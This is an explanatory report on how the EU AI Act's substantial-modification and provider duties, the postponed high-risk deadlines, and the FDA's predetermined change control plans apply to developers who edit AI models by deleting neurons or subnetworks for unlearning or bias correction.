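The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used to select job applicants and certain AI products, such as some medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under other EU law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists the requirements for these systems, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The paper comes from a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

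A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets these requirements. A change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition is based on a change's effects rather than the technique used, and doesn't mention removing subnetworks. The number of neurons deleted therefore doesn't determine whether an edit is substantial, and deleting only 50 could count if it makes the system less accurate.

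Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including "unlearning interventions". In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

Anyone who substantially modifies a system takes on the duties of its provider. A hospital that deletes neurons from a high-risk system it bought could therefore have to arrange the new assessment itself. These duties go further than the deployer duties that Ma and colleagues discuss.

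Under general EU guidance on product safety, a new assessment needn't repeat tests of aspects that a modification didn't affect. This is sensible for a machine with a new motor, but a developer who deletes neurons from a model often can't tell which aspects are unaffected without repeating the tests.

Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's estimate of a patient's risk sets another system's alarm threshold. Updating the first system could make the second less reliable, even if the update improves the first and the second is unchanged. A bias edit could do the same by shifting the scores a model passes to other systems, so the developer should test the connected systems together.

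These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. According to the National Law Review, those products include medical devices, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

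Systems on the market before a cut-off date get a grace period, but a significant change to their design after that date makes the full set of duties apply. It isn't clear whether deleting a small subnetwork would count as a significant change, so a developer relying on the grace period should get legal advice before editing the model.

The amendments also help with testing by allowing more developers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The high-risk requirements address both bias and poor accuracy, so a developer who reduces bias still has to check how the edit affected accuracy.

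### The FDA's guidance on planned changes

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices ask for approval of future changes in advance. Its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), updates a version from December 2024. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a manufacturer includes the plan in its original application and can then make the changes the FDA has authorised without submitting a new application.

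Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* reports that such a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. This outline doesn't mention removing subnetworks. If a language model used as a medical assistant counts as a device, its developer could try to include bias edits in the plan, with a limit on how many neurons they may delete and the tests that each edited model must pass. A deletion outside the plan would not be authorised in advance, and the developer would have to find out whether it needs a new application.
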